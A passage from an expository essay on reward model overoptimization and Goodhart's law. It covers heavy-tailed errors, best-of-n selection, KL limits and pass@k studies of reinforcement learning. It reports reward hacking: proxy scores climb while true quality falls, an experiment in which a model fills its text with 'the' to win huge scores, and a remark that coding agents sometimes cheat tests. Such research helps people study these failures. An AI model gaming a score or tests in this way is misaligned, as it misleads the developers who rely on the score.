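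Kwa and colleagues prove both cases. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential curve, and V has no upper limit, the average of V rises without limit as t rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently thinner, the average of V returns to its value in the whole population. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, because the selection has found only large errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay by two of them, adds that a heavy-tailed error does little harm if V has an even heavier tail, since the highest scores then come mostly from V.

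Errors with exponential tails are the borderline case. Gui and colleagues work this out for a true value with a fixed maximum. As n grows, the pick's true value approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. They gave the true value V twice the standard deviation of the error X, which makes the correlation between score and true value about 0.89, higher than the 0.8 in the normal model's table. With normal errors, true value kept rising. In five of the six combinations they tried with moderately heavy-tailed errors, true value peaked somewhere between a hundred and a thousand samples and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked only near the largest number of samples. With errors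 from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, picking never did noticeably better than chance.

A heavy tail can take many samples to cause a decline, though. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, true value always declined within 512 samples when errors came from a t-distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is also heavy and the decline must come eventually, but true value was still rising at 512 samples.

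El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a similar result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The tail of the error determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form). When the error is independent, V falls back only to the average, so picking by the measure wastes effort but does no worse than picking at random.

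### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. Without independence, a light-tailed error is no longer enough to make picking safe.

Their counterexample is simple. V is standard normal, and the score is exact whenever V is above 1 or below −1. Between those limits the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Yet a score above 10 comes from an output whose true value is above 10 with a probability of less than one in 10²³, and from a mediocre output with a lucky error with a probability of about one in two million. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from mediocre outputs. (Kwa and colleagues say that the average of V tends to 0. The limit is actually 1, the top of the noisy band, because outputs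 with a higher V need less luck. Either way, V stops rising.)

Picking does worse if the noise is greatest among bad outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed but their spread varies with the true value, the pick tends towards whichever true value has the widest spread. If that value is below average, heavy picking does worse than choosing at random.

For problems with checkable answers, picking the top-scoring answer fails when the highest-scoring wrong answer beats the highest-scoring right one. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and scores are normally distributed within each group. Wrong answers have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while right answers have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of five right answers then scores about 2.7, and the best of five wrong ones about 1.7. With 50,000 of each, the top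 scores are about 5.7 for right answers and 6.4 for wrong ones. The top scores are equal at about 900 samples in total, and beyond that picking increasingly returns wrong answers.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) found this pattern to be common. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In about 71% of cases, right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores varied more. If the scores were exactly normal, accuracy in all those cases would eventually fall to zero.

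Dependence between the goal and the error can also make lighter tails worse, contrary to the usual advice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a goal that averages 1 and can't fall below 0, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the goal is small. The error has a minimum size η, and its density falls as 1/xᵇ. Among outputs scoring above a high threshold m, the average goal is about (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹. At m = 10η this is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for the lighter tail, b = 5. Optimizing the score therefore drives the goal toward 0, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. But when the goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more, they find that the goal can still rise without limit even if the two are dependent.

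The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* listed independence as an assumption that fails in practice. For example, people may find ambitious plans harder to evaluate, and such plans also vary more in how much good they do. A reviewer of the essay objected more strongly, arguing that the worry about proxies is usually that they behave differently in different domains. Human experts may judge ordinary research proposals well, but a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation would break the usual link between their rating and its quality. The reviewer did not expect the resulting errors to resemble independent random noise. This criticism limits what we can infer from the light-tailed theorem, but the rare-flaw example and the contest between right and wrong answers don't depend on independence.

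### A small KL divergence can conceal a large failure

Developers often try to limit overoptimization by keeping the optimized model's KL divergence from the base model small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution of outputs has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence.

Their construction takes a threshold t, raises the probability of a score above t to c/t, and scales down everything else. A fraction c/t of the outputs now score at least t, so the average score rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is approximately

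KL ≈ (c/t)·ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. Increasing the share of outputs that score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ raises the average score by at least 10. The divergence is only 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for picking the better of two random outputs. The other 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are distributed as before. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity cannot change much when the divergence is tiny, so if V is light-tailed, its average barely improves.

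The trick fails when scores are normally distributed, because the probability of exceeding t is then roughly e^(−t²/2). The divergence therefore grows as c·t/2 instead of shrinking.

The theorem carries over to language models because a model builds its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution of outputs therefore corresponds to some setting of the next-token probabilities. The theorem proves only that bad distributions exist within a small divergence, not that an optimizer will find them. Best-of-n makes any kind of output at most n times as common, so the example's rise from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ would take at least ten trillion samples, and the divergence would then be about 29 nats. The danger is greater for methods that can make a rare output common without first drawing it by chance. But Kwa and colleagues prove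 that when error is light-tailed and independent, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches an arbitrarily high true value as the penalty weakens.

Catastrophic failure at a tiny divergence also requires enormous errors. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if all errors lie within a range of width M, a divergence of d nats can change the average gap between score and true value by at most M·√(d/2). If score and true value both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change the average gap by at most about 0.024.

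Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced such errors in a reinforcement learning experiment. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a score that combined the output of an ordinary reward model, treated as the true value, with a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the text contained the word "the". Although the training algorithm adjusted its penalty to hold the divergence near a target of 0.5, the score passed a billion as the model filled its text with "the". Capping the reward would have prevented this, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

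### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, each up to 133 tokens long.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential curves and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the highest values in a sample to estimate how slowly the tail thins out. If a distribution is heavy-tailed, the estimate should settle as the number of high values included changes. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the same estimator separately for each prompt, since tails can differ between prompts. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts, for which the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on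 random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The highest-scoring string scored 2.2377. Llama would almost never write it. The natural logarithm of its probability was −1339.70, equivalent to an average probability of about 1 in 24,000 for each of its 133 tokens.

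To see whether this string would allow a catastrophic failure, the paper considers a model that outputs it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. The model's divergence from Llama would be 0.01·(ln 0.01 + 1339.70), or 13.35 nats. Llama's average reward is −0.3329, so the average reward would rise by only 0.01·(2.2377 + 0.3329), or about 0.026. (The paper prints minus signs before 1339.70 and 0.3329, but its stated results require plus signs.) Best-of-n would reach the same divergence with about 1.7 million samples and, if scores are normally distributed, would raise the score by about five standard deviations. The string is therefore a very inefficient way to get a high score.

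These results are evidence against very heavy tails in two models from 2024 or earlier, but much weaker evidence against rare flaws. If a flaw affects one text in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 will miss it about 85% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tail of the score and inferred that the error was probably light-tailed. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues knew that other researchers had seen true quality fall when optimizing against reward models, and they thought such dependence was the most likely explanation.

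Later studies have directly measured the true value of the highest-scoring outputs. Gui and colleagues used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of a model with a task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. In one of them, which used a Starling 7B model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs cut accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking one at random. Predicting such failures from the shape of the score distribution worked worse than guessing. The rate at which a reward model ranked a right answer above a wrong one predicted them almost as well as a direct measure of the top scores did.

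In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the scorer's input. The scorer, a reward model called Tulu-3 8B, picked from up to 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When it was given both question and answer, accuracy did not clearly decline as the number of samples grew, but when it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four samples and was six percentage points lower at 256. Removing the question also changed the input's format, and that may have mattered more than the missing question, because masking the question without changing the format did not produce a clear decline.

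Yano and colleagues sampled much further into the tail, drawing up to 8,192 samples. Overall accuracy usually kept rising despite the greater variability of wrong answers. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. But on the problems they classed as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Some fall was expected because they sorted the problems by whether accuracy declined, but its size shows how large a decline can go unnoticed in an average. Overall accuracy may have held up partly because many of the score distributions had shorter upper tails than a normal curve.

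Picking can also fail outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. It reports that picking from more candidates increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too high.

So far, picking with current reward models has mostly helped, but it has failed on particular tasks and problems. Nobody has shown that the models' errors are light-tailed far beyond the samples tested.

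### When the edge of what is possible decides

Picking can also fail without any flawed outputs or heavy tails, as in the circle example in Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*. If U and V have a correlation of 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5, the circle removes only about one point in 5,000, so the correlation hardly changes.

| Score U | Draws needed, on average, to exceed it | Average V at that score |
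|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 800 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 20,000 | 2.7 |
| 4.0 | 180,000 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 130 million | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 45 trillion | 0.9 |

V stops rising when U reaches about 3.7. Based on the correlation alone, V would be about 3.6 at U = 4.5, but no point inside the circle with that U has a V above 2.18.

A real limit of this kind might be a fixed budget that a design must divide between what the score measures and what it leaves out. At ordinary scores the budget is large enough for both, and good designs do well on both. At the very highest scores, the whole budget has gone to the measured part. But in this example true value starts to fall only after tens of thousands of draws, and it is still well above average after 130 million. Whether a boundary matters in practice depends on how close it is to the ordinary range.

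### Five outputs and two scores

Wahi compares three ways of optimizing against a score: changing a model's weights, picking among its outputs, and revising the standing instructions in its prompt. In a calculation small enough to check by hand, a model has five possible outputs. Each output gets two imperfect scores, A and B, as follows.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
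|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single random output has an expected true reward of 0.3085. The effect of best-of-n depends on how likely it is to return each output. If F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a given output, and G is the same probability for the output ranked just below it, then best-of-n returns the given output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. Under score A, for example, output c ranks just above output b, with F = 0.96 and G = 0.80, so best-of-8 returns c with probability 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or about 55%.

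| Samples | True reward, picking by A | True reward, picking by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Score A is accurate about the common outputs but overrates two rare ones, d and e. With few samples, picking by A replaces the worthless output a with b and c, and true reward more than doubles. With more samples, d and then e appear and are picked instead. From 87 samples onwards, picking by A is worse than not picking at all. Score B overrates the most common output, so picking by B lowers true reward from the start.

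Wahi also tried two stand-ins for other kinds of optimization. The first, representing flexible training, multiplied each output's probability by an exponential function of its score. Under A, true reward rose to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. The second, representing a limited change of prompt, could shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. True reward ended at 0.60 under A, because the method couldn't concentrate entirely on e, but at 0.04 under B, where the harmful output was already common. Wahi concludes that a method's vulnerability doesn't depend only on how far it can move from the base model, since a short move towards an overrated output can do more harm than a long move away from it.

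A developer who checked these scores on the base model's ordinary outputs would reject B at once, because its correlation with true reward is about −0.43. The check would not catch A, which has a correlation of about 0.93.

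## Does training a language model on a score pick among its outputs or create new ones?

Reinforcement learning uses the score to guide its search throughout training, but it can still do little more than make some of the base model's ordinary outputs more common. If that happens in practice, the statistics of picking from a fixed population should describe the results fairly well.

### A reward model in place of people

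Finding out when optimizing a proxy starts to harm the true value requires measuring the true value repeatedly, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people and treating its score as the true value. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimized a GPT-3 language model against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

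With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. These formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the base model's average:

best-of-n: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly it falls back. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score declines more gently and returns to the base level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

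Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6 nats). The formula then predicted new results well for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

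These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest was a sponge among 10 answers, a tornado among 100 and a pothole among 30,000. The gold model scored these answers 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same gain in gold score. For best-of-n, the divergence grows only with ln n, so reaching 50 nats would take around 10²² samples. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that divergence affects neither the training score nor the gold score, as when training makes a model prefer one harmless phrase to another. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using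 KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized. Penalizing the divergence during training didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look far more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher gold peak. Best-of-n only picks among a model's outputs, and that was enough to cause overoptimization, so a falling true value is not evidence that a model has started to write new kinds of output.

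### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues argue that regressional Goodhart cannot account for their experiment's decline in gold score, because in the normal model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, the real share of any above-average proxy score is the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. They prove nearly the same result for small, bounded noise.

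Their explanation is mostly extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. They interpret α as a sign of regressional error and β as a sign of extremal error.

The argument is sound for the noise it assumes, but other kinds of independent error can also make true value rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues' simulations of best-of-n showed this for heavy-tailed errors, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the noise may violate their assumptions. A fall below the base model's level would be stronger evidence that the errors are not independent, because independent errors can bring true value back down no lower than its average. The best-of-n formula predicts such a fall at a large enough distance, but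 this extrapolates from a fitted curve.

Extremal error also has an unusual meaning in best-of-n, because the proxy's training pairs and the candidates all come from the language model. The best of 60,000 answers to one prompt differs from the answers the proxy was trained on only in being much rarer. The relationship between proxy and gold can evidently change even among answers from the same model.

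Overoptimization can happen without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with those methods in 2024, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

### How much optimization the preference data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data and saw this, but they found no clean law. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the optimized model may move at most K nats from the base model, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

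√min(log M, K)

The derivation treats the scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising the average of a normal distribution by m standard deviations requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats limits the gain to σ√(2K).

The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only some fraction p of them will suit a given prompt. Even with the exact reward of every suitable response known, the best choice is the highest, which is the maximum of about 2pM normal draws. Its expected value is at most about σ√(2·ln(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also prove that a gain of the same order is achievable by using the M comparisons on every possible pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals their full order, and then choosing the best suitable one.

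To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score, then compared these peaks across amounts of training data.

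With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. With noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits still accounted for about 95% to 96%. A line in log M did almost as well as the proposed √log M law, accounting for 99.0% with the smallest proxy, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the gains grow slowly than it is for the exact formula. Using 500 times as much data raises √log M by only 40%.

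The same pattern held for tilting, the exponential reweighting by score that Wahi also used. Tilting gives the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so Aouad and colleagues treat it as an idealized version of that training. They conclude that reward optimization is much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons.

That conclusion follows partly from the experiment's design. Best-of-n and tilting both reweighted the same 8,192 responses that the base model had already written, so tilting could never add a response to the pool or move more than ln 8,192, about 9 nats, away from it. Aouad and colleagues leave real training, in which the model writes new responses, to future work. They also compared only the peaks, so their results don't explain the decline afterwards. Their theory doesn't explain it either, because it assumes that the proxy is the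 best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, and choosing by such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward, however strongly one optimizes.

### Success in many attempts

In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer matches the known solution or passes a set of tests. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Coding agents sometimes find ways to cheat the tests, but the score is usually much closer to the true value than a reward model's score is. These tasks are therefore useful for studying how far training takes a language model beyond what it could already do.

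The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k reflects what a model can produce, because a right answer counts even if nobody could pick it out from the other samples. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Training that raises its pass@1 on that problem from 1% to 90% would raise its pass@256 only from 92% to nearly 100%.

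*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare base models with their trained versions. The comparison covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

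They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. These are its results, in percent:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
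| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Most of that drop came late in training. Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms gave more mixed results than their headline claim suggests. On the new Omni-MATH problems, the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% within 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, an easier set, all six did slightly better than the base model.

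The trained models also solved few problems that their base models couldn't. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American contest for strong school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 with repeated sampling. Its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model hadn't solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more probable outputs.

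Some of the base model's successes could have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read its solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had solved six problems where they could clearly judge its solutions, and for five of these it had produced at least one valid solution. The programming results are also hard to attribute to guessing, since a program must pass all its tests.

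Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model performed well above its base model at every number of attempts, because it learned new methods from the stronger model's solutions.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for a corresponding difference inside the models by tracing which attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, took part in solving problems. Distillation and fine-tuning on worked solutions brought many new heads into use. During reinforcement learning, heads kept coming into use and dropping out again, and few additions remained at the end. This fits Yue and colleagues' account, but it's indirect evidence. In a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, switching off the new heads raised the score on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to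 53.3%.

### How training loses rare solutions

GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, works from small groups of answers. For each problem it samples a group, often eight, and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems where it has the most to learn.

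When a group does contain a right answer, it will often be a common kind of right answer. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let μ be the probability that an answer is right, τ the probability of some rare kind of right answer, and N the group size. The chance that a group changes the model without containing the rare kind is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

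The chance that a group affects training but lacks the rare kind is the share of groups that lack it, minus the share that lack it and are all right or all wrong, since those have no effect. If half of all answers are right and the rare kind makes up one answer in a hundred, this chance is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 8% for groups of 256. Because probabilities must add up to one, reinforcing the common solutions tends to take probability away from the rare one.

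Losing a rare solution does no harm on a problem that also has a common one. The harm probably comes on problems where only the rare approach works. Consistent with this, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses at large k to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that training mostly changes a model's preferences among its existing openings, within the first few tokens of a response, and that the opening affects whether the model can find the solution.

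*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard training similarly suppressed improbable uses of individual words such as "wait" and "however", which often start a new line of reasoning.

These losses are partly avoidable. Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to groups in which most answers were already right. With groups of eight answers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% under ordinary GRPO to 70.3%. So some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported comes from the particular training method rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

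### Can training go beyond the base model's range?

Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion often point to the length of training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer. ProRL reported lasting gains in the range of solvable problems on some hard programming tasks and on tasks unlike its training data, but no further gains on others. Huang and colleagues kept training stable for about 3,000 steps by protecting improbable words, but their main results measure average accuracy, which can rise without the model becoming able to solve any new problems.

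Experiments from 2026 on ordinary training mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples, but these problems weren't far beyond its ability, since a single sample was right 23.5% of the time. A small test with Qwen3-14B in *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training raised the score by 2.1 points with one attempt, but the base model scored higher with 64.

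Cai and colleagues found the same for standard training, but not for a procedure that added a teacher's solutions. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Their alternative began by sampling each problem 256 times to find those that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems, continued with reinforcement learning, and ran the whole procedure three times. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models.

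Sixty worked solutions are very few compared with ordinary distillation, so most of the training signal came from the score. But the solutions came from outside, on problems where reinforcement learning had nothing to learn from. The result suggests that a small hint can let a search continue past the point where it would have stopped, but it doesn't show that the score alone would have been enough.

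The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to an early pre-training checkpoint, before any fine-tuning on solutions, improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the same checkpoint was first trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made solutions it could already produce more likely. The first result is evidence that a model can expand the set of problems it can solve without a teacher. However, 32 attempts is a modest test, because pass@32 can also improve when solutions the model would previously have found in a thousand attempts become common.

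A different objection is that mathematics problems are the wrong place to look. An agent that uses tools can act on what it learns along the way, which repeated sampling of single answers doesn't capture. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some were bridge questions, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director before it can search for the nationality. Others needed two searches that didn't depend on each other. For comparison, they also tested mathematics problems, which they left out of training. There were 100 of each, and each agent had 64 attempts:

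| Task | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues call the result for bridge questions a substantial expansion, but it's a net gain of four problems. The mathematics row indicates how many problems can be gained or lost by chance. On the two search tasks combined, the agent gained ten problems and lost two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the gain was probably real, though small. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems lowered the count for bridge questions to 73, which suggests that the agent's own trial and error mattered. Zhai and colleagues attribute even this improvement to a shift towards strategies that the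 base model already used, mainly in how it combined the search results.

These experiments give good evidence that short, standard training runs mainly make outputs the base model already samples more likely. They also include counterexamples which show that training is not always limited to those outputs. Most of the experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

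### Why practical reach matters more than non-zero probability

A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so every finite text has a probability above zero too. In that strict sense, training never creates an output that the base model couldn't have written. But the same is true of a program that picks tokens at random, as Yue and colleagues note. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program would produce a particular 1,000-token solution once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* therefore distinguishes exact support, the outputs with non-zero probability, from empirical support, the outputs that appear in the samples actually drawn.

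Training on a score can reinforce an output only after the model has sampled it. Suppose a problem comes up 100 times in training and the model makes eight attempts each time. If its success rate is one in a thousand, it has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in those 800 attempts. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is below 0.1%, and training on that problem alone will almost certainly achieve nothing.

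*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this idea in an artificial world where a model must learn to switch to a new action after its own failures. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action. Training strengthened the old habits when this number was below a threshold, but above it the model adopted the new action and applied it across different rules. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck, so a single run could mislead in either direction. The experiments covered one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms, and the fitted threshold didn't carry over to new model sizes. Still, the results explain how careful researchers could run similar experiments and reach opposite conclusions.

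The spread of a new action across rules also shows how training could produce outputs that the base model would almost never produce. Suppose a hard problem takes ten independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for sampling to find a solution in practice. But easier problems might need only one or two of the steps, and the model will sometimes solve those. If training on them raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem about 35% of the time.

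The maize breeders similarly combined gene versions scattered over many plants. Best-of-n cannot do this because it only chooses among finished answers. The trained model in the example is 17.6 nats from the base model. At the same divergence, best-of-n would need about 120 million samples, and the whole set would have only about a 1% chance of containing a full solution. Whether real skills combine so neatly is an empirical question, and steps in a proof are rarely independent. But the example does show that training can reach a solution that sampling is very unlikely to find.

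Training against a reward model can also avoid the main obstacle in these experiments. When eight answers to a checkable problem are all wrong, they all earn 0, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A reward model will usually give eight poor answers slightly different scores, so GRPO can reinforce the better-scoring ones from the start. Kwa and colleagues' experiment with the word "the" is an extreme case, since more uses of the word meant a higher score and training could gradually fill the text with it. Results from checkable tasks may therefore understate how far training can move a language model when scores can differ by small amounts, whether or not the resulting outputs are any good.

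## What happens when a search builds inputs unlike any the score was tested on?

A reward model, an image classifier and a network that predicts how well a protein works are all learned scores. Developers fit each one to a set of examples, so its values are reliable only for inputs similar to those examples. Many networks can fit the same examples equally well and still give very different scores to an input that resembles none of the examples.

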